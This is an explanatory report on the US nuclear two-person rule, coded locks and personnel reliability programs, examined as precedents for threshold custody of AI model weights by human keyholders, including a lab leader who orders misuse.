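# The Nuclear Two-Person Rule and Personnel Reliability Programs as Precedents for AI Weight Keyholders

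## What are keyholders for, and why look to nuclear weapons?

Companies that build advanced AI have to decide who must agree before anyone can copy or unlock the weights of their strongest model. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they hold nearly everything it can do. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. The thief needs the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (chunks of text usually a bit shorter than a word). Those prices are a couple of years old, but the large gap between training and running costs matters more than the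 exact figures. The developer also cannot monitor or restrict a copy on somebody else's machines.

A keyholder is a person who must give approval, or contribute a share of a cryptographic key, before anyone can access the protected weights. Keyholders make more sense for weights than for most of a lab's other secrets. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and any of them could leak it from memory. Many people also use the weights, but as RAND points out, hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, so a company can require approval to copy it without stopping everyone's work.

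The US military has faced a similar problem since the late 1950s. Its two-person rule requires at least two authorized people, each able to detect a wrong act by the other, for any sensitive task involving a nuclear weapon. The Defense Department also uses a Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) to certify, monitor and, when necessary, remove the people who do this work. Many weapons also have locks that keep them from working until someone enters a code held elsewhere. AI developers now apply similar rules to model weights, so it matters what the nuclear rules were for.

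### Threshold custody

The simplest arrangement is one trusted keyholder, but it fails if that person steals the weights or dies. Requiring two people to act together protects against a single thief but makes a lockout more likely, since losing either person locks everyone out. Threshold custody, or k-of-n, addresses both problems. The lab gives shares to n people, and any k of them together can grant access, but fewer than k cannot.

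In a 2-of-3 scheme, the head of security, a senior researcher and a board member might each hold a share of the key that decrypts the weights. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing. If the key is the number 7, a randomly chosen slope of 3 gives the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. The three keyholders each get one point on the line, (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, so any two keyholders can find where it crosses the axis and recover the key. One point isn't enough, because a line through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that someone with one share learns nothing about the key. Schemes that require k keyholders replace the line with a curve that takes k points to determine.

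The choice of k and n has consequences that are easy to miss:

| Scheme | Smallest groups that can open the weights | Shares the lab can lose | Refusals needed to block access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2-of-2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 10 | 2 | 3 |

The last column matters most for what follows. A 2-of-3 scheme still works if one share is lost, but for the same reason, one objector can't stop the other two keyholders from going ahead.

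### Two threats

A rogue individual is someone with authorized access who acts without orders or against them, such as an engineer who wants to sell the weights or an administrator under blackmail. Threshold custody works well against this threat because the engineer needs an accomplice and has to find one without alerting someone honest. An outside hacker who has stolen one keyholder's credentials faces much the same obstacle.

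Now suppose the chief executive wants a private copy of the model, without its safety restrictions, to help swing an election. The instruction goes through ordinary channels to two keyholders, who confirm that it came from the chief executive and turn their keys. Nobody has broken a rule. This is a sanctioned order, meaning one that is authentic and comes through the proper chain of command, whether or not it is wise or lawful.

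The two cases differ in the route the person takes, and rank has little to do with it. A chief executive who logs in at midnight and tries to copy the file alone is a rogue individual, and a second keyholder stops that attempt as readily as one by a junior engineer. The second keyholder offers less protection when the chief executive gives the keyholders orders. If the chief executive also appoints them and can fire them, a 2-of-3 scheme may be closer to 1-of-1 in practice. Work on weight security has mostly concerned theft. RAND, for example, limited its study to the risk that someone steals, copies or mimics the weights, which leaves out a leader who misuses a model the company already owns.

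### How the nuclear rules came about

In the early years, the United States controlled its nuclear bombs largely by keeping the nuclear material in separate capsules. The military could get the capsules only if the president ordered the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, to hand them over. A lone airman with a bomb but no capsule could not cause a nuclear explosion.

That protection disappeared with a change in design. In 1957, "sealed-pit" weapons began entering the stockpile with everything needed for a detonation already inside the case, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). William Stevens was an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical and safety systems of US warheads, and he worked on one of these weapons. Around the same time, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, began keeping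 loaded aircraft on round-the-clock alert. As a result, the number of complete weapons grew, and more people handled them.

In January 1958 an Air Force safety group reviewed the warhead meant for the first US long-range missiles. The group recorded in a stock paragraph that this warhead, like all the others it had investigated, was open to sabotage. Anyone who knew the circuits and had "a handful of equipment, a little time and the intent" could set it off at full scale. The main protection was physical security, meaning guards and fences, which do little to stop someone who works inside.

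Fred Charles Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, was working on this problem. RAND published the memorandum *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* on 15 October 1958, and Wellerstein (2018) ranks it as a key document in the history of nuclear safety. Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons and making more use of sensors that keep a weapon inert until it meets the conditions of real use. In a later recollection, which Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces, he described his advice as having two people in charge of critical controls at all times, plus coded locks. Stevens credits the same work with helping to establish formal screening of people in sensitive posts, an ancestor of today's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP).

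The documents suggest that the study's recommendations were carried out unevenly. Iklé, however, remembered General Curtis LeMay hearing about the study and quickly ordering "a blizzard of actions" that implemented every one.

Paired control came quickly. By 1959 the Strategic Air Command's bombers were getting a cockpit switch, nicknamed the War-Peace Switch, which a second crew member had to operate before the aircraft could release a nuclear bomb. Sandia had proposed the switch mainly to prevent accidental releases, but others besides Iklé were also thinking about the people handling the weapons. Stevens traces both the two-person rule and the screening program partly to John Rawlings, an Air Force lieutenant colonel on the early safety groups, who saw that hardware could never make the weapons safe enough without disciplined crews.

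The coded locks took much longer. In December 1960, Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases with a congressional committee. According to *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014), Agnew saw German fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear bombs and asked the young US soldier guarding them what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

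Sandia engineers had already briefed Agnew on a switch that closed only on receiving a coded signal, and Agnew connected the two. An early version took a four-digit code, and two custodians each knew only two of the digits. This was a crude 2-of-2 scheme, because either custodian could find the missing digits in at most a hundred guesses. Three committees studied the idea. Some people involved thought ordinary security was enough, and the armed services insisted on changing the name from "Prescribed" to "Permissive" Action Link.

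On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, both American and allied. Other weapons got them later or not at all. Dan Reiter's reference article *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* names naval weapons as the notable exception to the use of locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer whom Burr quotes, said the Minuteman missiles, the core of the land-based force, had no locking codes until 1977. That was nineteen years after Iklé's memorandum, so "every one of the recommendations" is an overstatement.

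### Always and never

The delay arose because the military wanted two things from its weapons, and locks helped with only one of them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, an announcement of a documentary, says weapons should always work if called upon and should never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malicious intent. In a passage excerpted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan credits Peter Feaver with the phrase "always/never dilemma" and thinks the commands "have been asked to do the impossible".

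Stevens describes safety devices and coded locks as open switches in the circuit that arms the weapon, which need to close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target, while a coded lock should close as soon as practicable after a valid authorization arrives, so that the force is ready in time. When these aims conflicted, readiness tended to take priority over safety. One modern bomb in Europe had a safety switch that needed a special signal, which the ageing F-4 aircraft that carried it couldn't send in flight. Stevens argued for having the loading crew send the signal at the last practicable moment on the ground. The Air Force instead bypassed the switch when loading the bomb, so the aircraft stood alert with one of the two protections against nuclear detonation disabled. According to Burr, Blair concluded that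 control of the most destructive US weapons had leaned toward "always" for much of the Cold War and since.

AI labs face a milder version of this. Paying customers expect a model to be available at all hours, and RAND lists that expectation among the reasons weights are hard to isolate. A lab that needed three people in a room every time a server restarted would soon face pressure to relax the rule.

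The important thing about "never" for AI is that it doesn't cover misuse by the authority in charge of the weapons. A Defense Department directive of June 1960 required every nuclear weapon system to have positive measures against deliberate arming or launching, except when carrying out emergency war orders or "when directed by competent authority". Stevens reads this as an answer to Iklé's main worry, and it is a good safeguard against an airman acting alone.

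The case for the locks was similar. In a memo attached to The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner listed what a coded lock might do: stop "an individual psychotic," meet the legal requirements of US control, and prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or seizure by an organized group or a foreign power. He did not list stopping a wrongful order from Washington. Wiesner added that the codes could be held at any level of command and that the government could release them to the custodians in the field in an emergency, so they would stay inside the chain of command under every option.

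If anything, the locks strengthened the president's control over nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories describes them as a practical way to improve that control, developed because the Kennedy administration wanted more assurance that nobody could use the weapons in NATO without the president's consent. The locks appealed to Kennedy because they prevented a German pilot or an American colonel from starting a nuclear war on his own initiative.

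The wording of "never" could cover slightly more than the hardware prevents. "Malicious intent" could in principle include a president's intent, and Burr gives the aim as preventing unlawful detonations as well as accidental ones. People might also check a leader where the locks can't, since a launch officer can refuse an order and a government can in theory give a key to someone outside the chain of command. Whether these schemes check the people at the top is therefore an open question, and it is the most important one for AI weights, where the person to check may be the head of the lab. To count as a check, a scheme would need at least one person who is free to refuse an authentic order and whose key the leader cannot simply give to someone else.

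## What does the two-person rule require?

The US Air Force calls the two-person rule its Two-Person Concept. The current text is in its Instruction 91-101, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, amended 2022). ("Surety" is the military's word for a weapon's combined safety, security and control.) Much of the wording comes from Instruction 91-104, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), which 91-101 replaced.

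Two people in a room don't satisfy the rule by themselves. A commander has to authorize each member of the pair, and a supervisor has to verify that each of them:

- holds certification under the Personnel Reliability Program
- knows the surety requirements of the task
- can promptly detect an incorrect act or an unauthorized procedure
- has completed nuclear surety training
- has an assignment to that particular task

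The ability to detect a wrong act matters most. A security guard who can't tell whether a technician has connected the right cable is no use as that technician's partner, even with a spotless record and years of service, because the guard could confirm only that the technician was there.

The pair must also watch each other until authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon. If one of them starts to do something wrong, the other must act immediately to stop it and then report it to a supervisor. Under the 2013 version, military personnel who ignored these duties violated Article 92 of the military's criminal code, which covers disobeying orders and regulations.

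The Air Force lowered its stated aim between the two versions. In 2013 the rule was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" a wrong act on a weapon, while the current text aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for one. The newer wording describes more accurately what a second person can do. It also fits the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the directive that sets the standards for all the services. The directive's glossary defines "prevent" as making an undesired event less likely, with no absolute assurance that it won't happen.

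### The no-lone zone

The rule applies in any area that contains a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. A critical component is a part that someone could bypass, activate or tamper with to help arm, launch or misdirect a weapon. The Air Force calls such an area a no-lone zone. Staff mark its entrances inside a building but put up no signs outside, presumably so that outsiders don't learn where the weapons are.

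Not everyone in the zone counts towards the required two people. An electrician who isn't qualified for nuclear work may enter only to do a specific job, and only with two qualified escorts who could recognize a wrong act. The guard who controls the entrance can't form a team with someone inside. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team either.

A violation occurs when a lone person in the zone has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage something. The Air Force defines opportunity as the time and physical proximity needed to do it, so a violation can occur even if nobody has touched anything. It also means that losing sight of a partner isn't always a violation. When three people are working together, one can go into a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the other two know where the third is. Even in a pair, one person may go briefly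 out of sight if constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible.

This makes the rule workable, but someone has to judge whether a gap was long enough to matter, and the people best placed to judge would often have to report themselves. At its European bases, the Air Force sends reports of violations to the wing commander, and a two-person team then inspects the affected parts and verifies their condition before anyone relies on them again.

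The Air Force also allows exceptions when the safety rules for a particular weapon system authorize them, or in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. War-plan exercises don't count as emergencies.

Another exception covers maintenance at missile launch centers. Once the critical components have been removed from the center, one qualified person may watch the door alone. The door must have two combination locks, and no individual may know both combinations. If the person at the door knows one of them, the maintenance team must also fit a numbered seal and confirm the number with someone off site. The Air Force accepts one person instead of two here because it has added these other safeguards.

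A single-seat fighter has no room for a second person. The Air Force forbids pilots with only interim certification to fly one loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot may. In the cockpit, vetting and locks must replace the second person required on the ground.

### What a missile crew does

Minuteman crews are the best-known example of the rule. Two officers work in an underground launch control center, each of which controls ten missiles. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, a history of the crews who served in South Dakota during the Cold War, describes their routine, and the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* gives a shorter account of a launch. It would have gone roughly like this:

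1. An alarm sounds and a coded message comes over the speakers.
2. The officers check the message against authentication codes, which crews called "cookies". Both must agree that it is authentic.
3. Each officer opens one padlock on a small red safe, which holds two launch keys.
4. The officers strap themselves in, and the deputy flips the switches that ready the missiles.
5. On the commander's count, both officers turn their keys at the same moment. The key switches are 12 feet apart, so nobody can reach both.
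6. A second launch center, or a command post in an aircraft, sends its own "vote" to launch.

The Park Service's accounts differ slightly on whether the crew opened the safe before or after checking the message. The discrepancy would make sense if the safe held the codes as well as the keys.

The same basic method is still in use. Wiese reports in *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the Air Force's website, that a launch requires votes from two separate crews, or four officers in two places. An officer quoted in the article says the purpose is to keep one crew from "going rogue".

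Although a launch requires votes from two crews, one crew can't block it by refusing. An officer can therefore stop their own crew's vote but not the launch. Wiese also reports that other launch centers can together override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. Suppose five crews can send votes to the same missile. Any two votes are enough, so four crews would have to refuse to leave too few votes for a launch. Even then, the Air Force can set the missiles to accept launch commands by radio from an aircraft.

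The Air Force designed it this way on purpose, so that the votes serve both "always" and "never".

The older Titan II missiles, which the United States retired in the 1980s, had weaker protection. In *Notes from the No Lone Zone*, Blaze, a computer scientist interested in security, describes visiting a preserved Titan site. Its safe had two padlocks, one for each launch officer, and the key switches were ten feet apart. But the safe held every code and key needed to launch, and there seems to have been no second crew to vote, so the two officers could apparently have launched without an order if they both agreed.

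One determined person might also have defeated the two-key control. Blaze noticed that ordinary screws held the launch console's maintenance panels in place, so someone left alone with it could have removed a panel and bypassed the key switches with a short length of wire. The distance of about twelve feet between the keys keeps one person from turning both, but preventing this kind of tampering depends on having a second person in the room.

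### Four devices that people confuse

People often lump all of this together as "two-man control". In fact it combines four devices, and each one fails in a different way.

| Device | How it works | Whom it stops | Who can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a second person | Two qualified people watch each other throughout a task | One person who wants to tamper unseen | Two people who cooperate, or one whose partner doesn't notice |
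| Joint action | Two people must each do part of the task, such as turning a key | One person who follows the normal procedure | Two people who cooperate, or one who bypasses the mechanism |
| Split knowledge | Nobody has all of a code or combination | Anyone who has only part of it | People who pool their parts |
| Coded lock | The weapon won't work until someone enters a code held elsewhere | Everyone on site, even if they all cooperate | Anyone who holds or receives the code |

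The U.S. Air Force defines split knowledge as keeping the full information from any individual or two-person team. Under a similar rule for hardware, called split-handling, no individual or pair may have access to all the components of a launch function that designers have divided between two or more of them. These rules are meant to stop two people from colluding, which the ordinary two-person rule can't do.

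Coded locks go further, because they can stop a whole crew. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes several kinds. A permissive action link is usually part of the warhead and blocks the circuits that prepare it to detonate. Strategic bombers have a "code enable system" that does the same for the bombs and cruise missiles they carry. Land-based missiles have a "positive enable system", which needs a code before the missile can launch. The department says the warhead locks are meant to "delay" unauthorized people while making authorized use easier. A thief with enough time and skill might get around a lock, so some warheads can also detect tampering and disable themselves.

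The code can also limit which missiles a crew can launch after a genuine order. If the president chooses a limited strike, the crews receive an unlock code that works only for the selected missiles, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. They have the keys to fire others but don't receive the codes for them.

A coded lock works only if its code is secret, and for years the Minuteman crews knew theirs. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, wrote that before 1977 the crews' launch centers had a panel with eight dials that had to read 00000000 for the missiles to accept a launch command. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair responded by citing a 1973 revision of the Air Force's own technical manual, which is strong evidence for his account. It states that the dials would normally be set to eight zeros,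 and the launch checklist had the crew turn a switch, with no step for entering a different code.

In 1977, the Strategic Air Command took the enable code out of the launch center and arranged for it to arrive with the launch order, to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. The command wanted to save money by cutting the number of crews. The remaining crews would have to go on alert more often, so it decided to let one officer nap during a shift. A sleeping officer couldn't watch the other. Blair quotes this explanation from the command's official history for that year, and says that officers had been napping all along.

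The coded lock was introduced partly because the Air Force had decided to do without a second officer watching some of the time. This was a reasonable trade, because an officer awake alone might find a way around a switch but couldn't look up a code that wasn't there. The lock also protected against two officers agreeing to launch, which the old rule had never covered, because they would lack the code too.

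### People who know how to defeat the weapon

The two-person rule assumes that each partner can recognize when the other is doing something wrong. That assumption fails if one of them knows a trick the other has never heard of.

The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories design the warheads, has a category of secret information called Sigma 14. It covers how a nuclear weapon might be vulnerable to a deliberate unauthorized detonation, including ways around the weapon's protections ("bypass scenarios"). The Department of Defense bans anyone with access to Sigma 14 from serving on a two-person team that could get close enough to a weapon to tamper with it. An assistant secretary of defense must tell each military service when its people receive this access, and the services must track them so that nobody assigns them to such a team.

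The ban dates from a directive that the Defense Department issued on 24 April 2013, giving the services six months to comply. The Air Force's older instruction, dated one day earlier, doesn't include the ban, but the current one does. The Air Force also excludes people whose personnel records carry an assignment limitation called code "M", which it covers in a separate instruction on unauthorized launches. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) cites a Defense Department "Instruction" with the same number as the 2013 directive, so the Defense Department has probably reissued the directive.

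The ban doesn't reflect on anyone's character, since people with Sigma 14 access have already earned a great deal of trust. It probably exists because a partner without this knowledge could watch them tamper with a weapon and see nothing wrong. Two Sigma 14 experts could follow what each other was doing, but they would also be the most dangerous possible pair if they cooperated. The department instead applied the idea of split knowledge to people's jobs, so that nobody who works on the weapon is supposed to know how to defeat it. As a result, some of the best-informed people can't do the work.

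### Collusion and Russia's third person

Russia has dealt with collusion by adding a third person. In *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability*, Moon, who managed part of the American program to help Russia secure its warheads, describes talks between the two countries that began in the 1990s. The Americans explained their two-person rule. Officers from the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Russian defense ministry that guards warheads, described a three-person rule, in which two people carried out any operation on a warhead while a supervisor monitored them.

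Having a supervisor as the third person has two advantages. Two workers who plan something together still have to get past someone else, and the supervisor has no task except to watch. The weakness is that the supervisor outranks both workers, so they may be less likely to object than equals would be if the supervisor wants the wrong thing done.

The Russians also kept groups apart. When Russia and the United States were designing a guard building for the rail points where Russia transferred its warheads, the Russians wanted bulletproof glass inside the operations center, and the Americans couldn't understand why. The glass separated the train's security crew from the site's guards while they exchanged custody documents. Both groups had the same clearances and access to warheads, and the glass made it harder for them to collude. American sites also restricted access, Moon writes, but didn't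 separate groups in this way.

Another method is to make partners unpredictable. Blaze points out that banks and casinos can rotate staff and assign jobs at the last minute, so that would-be conspirators don't know whom they will be working with. Titan crew members, by contrast, trained and worked shifts with the same people for months or years. The Air Force presumably wanted teams that worked well together, which helps in a complicated job, but familiar partners are also easier to recruit into a conspiracy.

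Officers of Russia's 12th Main Directorate usually spent most of their careers at one remote base, and their families lived close together. Moon thinks this helped them notice odd behavior quickly, but it would also have given two potential accomplices many years to get to know each other. This evidence describes Russian practice up to 2013, when the American assistance ended, and that practice may have changed since.

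### What the crew is checking

None of these devices checks whether an order is a good one. When a message arrives, a missile crew checks whether it is authentic. According to War on the Rocks, present-day crews open their safes and compare the codes inside with the codes in the message. If the codes match, the order came through the proper channel, but the codes would also match for a reckless order from the president.

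The U.S. Air Force defines an unauthorized launch as a deliberate launch before the execution of an emergency war order. By that definition, a launch that carries out an authentic war order can't be unauthorized, whatever the reason for the order. For safety design, the Air Force also treats targeting data as valid on receipt if it comes through national command channels. Department of Defense policy begins by naming the president as the sole authority for using nuclear weapons.

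The duty to stop an "unauthorized act" gives an officer no reason to stop a partner who is obeying a real order. Whether the officer may refuse an order because it is unlawful is a separate legal question.

The crew may not know enough to judge the order. Titan officers selected "Target 1", "Target 2" or "Target 3", and most of them didn't know where those targets were, although a former crew member told Blaze that officers at certain bases could find out. Blaze observes that none of the thirteen steps on their launch checklist was to stop and think about what would happen next. The former officers Blaze met were thoughtful people who understood what the weapons would do, and none doubted how they would have responded to an order.

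The Air Force looks for that certainty when it chooses its crews. According to Wiese, the reliability program is meant to remove both people who might launch without the president's order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when the order came.

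## How are nuclear custodians vetted, watched and removed?

Commanders use the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) to decide who may join a two-person team and when someone has to leave it. The rules are in a Department of Defense manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). Its last amendment, in May 2022, only updated references and office names. The department has since been renamed the Department of War, and its official list, *DoW Issuances*, showed no later version as of July 2026. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints the manual with the service's own additions, which describe much of the daily practice.

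The Department of Defense calls the PRP "the commander's program". A unit's commander normally serves as its certifying official, who judges whether each subordinate is reliable enough for nuclear duty. A higher-level reviewing official must approve any decision to end someone's certification. Clinicians, security offices and colleagues supply information but do not make the decision.

Suppose the Air Force assigns a newly commissioned lieutenant to a Minuteman crew.

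### Which jobs need certification

The department sorts nuclear jobs by the harm their holders could do. A critical position usually combines access to a weapon with enough technical knowledge to tamper with it in a way that normal monitoring could miss. A position is also critical if its holder controls launch codes or similar material, or can "directly or indirectly" cause a weapon's launch or use. Someone in a controlled position has access without that technical knowledge, controls entry to a weapons area, or serves as an armed guard for weapons.

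The lieutenant therefore holds a critical position, as do people who handle the codes for the weapons' own locks. Crane operators who lift weapons and people who issue keys and combinations to weapon storage sites hold controlled positions. A cook on the same base as these workers needs no certification.

Access means the opportunity to tamper, so a properly escorted visitor, such as an electrician in a no-lone zone, doesn't count as having access. Commanders must certify only as many positions as the mission needs and review the list every year.

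Air Force security forces have their own reliability program with the same essential elements as the Personnel Reliability Program, and NATO countries whose troops have access to American nuclear weapons must run an equivalent national program.

### Getting certified

Screening starts before the lieutenant moves to the missile base. A commander where she received her commission checks her against the PRP standards, normally within 60 days after she learns of the assignment. Her old unit must keep watching her until she arrives and pass on anything that might matter.

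At the base, her new squadron commander becomes her certifying official and reviews her record again. A critical position requires Top Secret eligibility, based on a favorable background investigation from the past five years, while a controlled position requires only Secret eligibility. The Air Force also enrolls its people in continuous vetting and has them complete a new security questionnaire every five years.

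A designated clinician then reads her health records, including mental health and dental records. Because she has never had nuclear duties and a commander did her first screening, the Air Force requires the clinician to read them from cover to cover. The clinician alone decides which medical facts could affect her suitability, but the squadron commander decides what to do about them.

The clinician does this review mostly from records. The clinician has to evaluate the candidate directly only if the records are inadequate, and that evaluation includes a mental health consultation only if something suggests one is needed. A lieutenant with clean records could therefore join a launch crew without a psychologist interviewing her for the job.

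The squadron commander also reads her personnel file and must interview her personally, separately from any routine welcome briefing. In the interview, the commander explains the standards and her duty to report her own problems and other people's. She must take a drug test, although the Air Force lets her take it up to 30 duty days after her certification. People in certain command-and-control positions also face random polygraph examinations about espionage and similar threats.

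The commander must then weigh these findings and make "an overall common sense judgment". The department lists warning signs under nine headings, from debt and drinking to misuse of computers, and gives reasons for overlooking many of them. Debt from a medical emergency, for example, is less worrying than debt from gambling. Unexplained wealth is also a warning sign.

The commander has no discretion over a few findings and must turn away anyone who has sold illegal drugs, has a severe substance use disorder, has lost their security clearance, or has ever taken a drug that could cause flashbacks. Cannabis use before joining the military doesn't automatically disqualify someone.

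If the unit needs the lieutenant before her Top Secret investigation is finished, the commander can grant her interim certification. She must already have a recent lower-level clearance and pass the rest of the screening. Entry lists and badges must show her interim status. Two people with interim certification can't be paired, presumably so that investigators have finished checking the background of at least one of them. The Air Force doesn't allow interim certification for controlled positions.

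### Being watched

The lieutenant's certification lasts as long as she stays in nuclear work, so the program depends on people noticing when she changes. Her squadron commander must observe her frequently and have enough personal contact to judge her. She must also agree to let the commander and the clinicians look into her off-duty life, including police records and credit reports.

Much of the information has to come from the custodian herself. The Department of the Air Force requires her to tell medical staff that she is in the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) before they treat her. She also has to tell her unit about any treatment that might affect her reliability, even if she got it off base or by video. If a clinician prescribes a sedative or another drug that could impair her decisions, the squadron commander has to be told immediately.

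A custodian must also report colleagues whose behavior might make them unreliable. The Air Force warns that failing to report can cast doubt on her own reliability, so she and her crew partner each have a reason to report the other for problems such as heavy drinking. The two-person rule makes them watch each other at the console, and the Personnel Reliability Program extends this to their lives outside work.

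The weakness is that an honest report can lead to someone losing their job. The department tries to make this less harmful by not treating removal as a punishment or as grounds for discipline. It also protects some private information. If a victim of sexual assault has chosen to report it confidentially, the clinician can advise the commander to suspend the victim without revealing why. Even so, a lieutenant who wants a career in missiles has a good reason not to report personal problems.

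Long absences also interrupt monitoring. If the lieutenant is away for more than 60 days and nobody can evaluate her during that time, the Air Force checks her health and personnel records for that period, and her commander has to interview her before she returns to duty.

### Being removed

The quickest step is suspension, which takes the lieutenant off nuclear duties without starting a case against her. Other people can recommend it, but only the certifying official can order it. A suspension initially lasts up to three months, and the commander can extend it three months at a time, up to a year in total. If the problem still affects her reliability, the Air Force requires the commander to decertify her by the end of that year.

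The commander must suspend a custodian for any suspected suicidal behavior until a mental health assessment is done, and must at least suspend a custodian after an alcohol-related incident.

When a custodian loses her certification, the squadron commander must give her written reasons within 15 working days. The reviewing official then examines the case, may ask her for an explanation, and must tell her the result within 15 working days of finishing the review. If the official approves the decertification, the decision goes on her permanent record; otherwise, the Air Force destroys the case file.

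The department's list of mandatory grounds for removal ends with "loss of confidence by the certifying official". Somebody else could check the other grounds, such as a revoked clearance or a diagnosis, but this one depends on the commander's judgment. A commander who no longer trusts a custodian must remove that person, even if no particular event caused the mistrust.

This power makes sense because a commander may notice that something is wrong well before it fits under one of the nine headings, and waiting for proof could be dangerous around nuclear weapons. But it gives the lieutenant few grounds to contest a decision. Her main protection is the reviewing official, who is also the squadron commander's superior and may be reluctant to overrule a subordinate on a matter of trust.

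Reinstating a custodian takes longer than removing her. The head of the service can approve her return, an authority the Air Force exercises through its headquarters office for nuclear policy. The reason for her removal must no longer exist. She can request reconsideration herself, but the request goes up the chain of command and must include recommendations from the two officials who removed her. Someone removed for alcohol use disorder must first complete treatment, a year of aftercare and a psychological evaluation. Anyone who returns must repeat the initial screening.

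### The Energy Department's version

The Energy Department has a separate scheme for people who work on warheads. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004) created it by merging two older schemes. The current rules, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR, *Human Reliability Program*), cover people who work with nuclear explosives or have access to the most sensitive quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium. They also cover people who only know about weaknesses in how these items are protected during transport.

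| | Defense Department's PRP | Energy Department's Human Reliability Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take someone off duty at once | The certifying official | The person's supervisor |
| Renewal of certification | Not required while the person stays in the position | Every 12 months |
| Psychological review | Health records, with a consultation if needed | An interview every year and a test at least every third year |
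| Routine alcohol testing | None required by the manual | Random test at least once a year |
| Past use of hallucinogens | Any use of a drug that could cause flashbacks is a bar | A bar if within five years, or if older use has caused flashbacks |
| Who makes the final decision on removal | The reviewing official | An under secretary, if the person appeals |

Supervisors have much more power under the Energy Department's rules than in the PRP. A supervisor who reasonably believes that a worker is unreliable must stop the worker's nuclear duties immediately, bar the worker from the areas where the nuclear material is kept, even with an escort, and notify management within 24 hours. In the PRP, the lieutenant's immediate supervisor would have to persuade the certifying official to suspend her.

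The medical review is also closer. A physician, helped by a psychologist, examines each worker every year. Anyone who takes five consecutive days of sick leave must see the program's medical staff in person before returning to normal duties. People who handle nuclear explosives may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a scheduled shift. Workers are sent home for 24 hours if a breath test shows an alcohol concentration of at least 0.02 percent, a quarter of the usual US driving limit.

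A technician who assembles a warhead sees a psychologist every year, while an officer who might launch it may never see a psychologist for certification. Perhaps the military assumes that commanders who live and train alongside their people will notice problems, but psychologists are trained to notice things that squadron commanders are not.

The Energy Department also gives workers more protection against removal. Temporary removal isn't in itself a reason to cut a worker's pay. To go beyond temporary removal, a management official must write up the case and base it on the types of behavior listed in the regulation. The list ends with any unusual conduct tending to show that a person is unreliable, so it isn't much narrower than loss of confidence, but the official must point to some conduct or circumstance. The senior federal manager at the site then decides whether to revoke the certification,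 and a government lawyer reviews the supporting report.

The worker can then ask for reconsideration or a hearing. According to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, an administrative judge later decides the case and an under secretary makes the final decision. Unlike the lieutenant, the worker can get a decision from someone who isn't one of their bosses. But the under secretary is a senior official of the same department, and the regulation requires any doubt about a person's eligibility to count against them.

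The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), issued in May, would have made these rules lapse after five years unless the department extended them. The department withdrew it on 9 July after receiving adverse comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). A companion proposal could still impose the five-year limit.

### What kind of person gets through

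The Personnel Reliability Program looks for people who won't misuse a weapon but will use one when ordered to. Candidates must be dependable, emotionally stable and able to work in an emergency, with sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". The underlying policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), defines reliability as a combination of traits that includes "unquestioned loyalty and allegiance to the United States". The Energy Department, whose workers don't launch weapons, defines it as the ability to follow security and safety rules.

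If the lieutenant told her squadron commander in the interview that she would turn her key only for an order she believed was lawful, nothing in the manual would bar her for saying so. The commander might take it as a sign of sound judgment, or as a poor attitude, which the department lists among the warning signs for emotional, mental and personality disorders. The commander might also simply lose confidence in her, which would require her removal.

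Most candidates can probably guess which answer is safer. The process therefore favors people who will carry out an authentic order without much hesitation. This fits the Air Force's stated aim of removing people who might not turn their keys.

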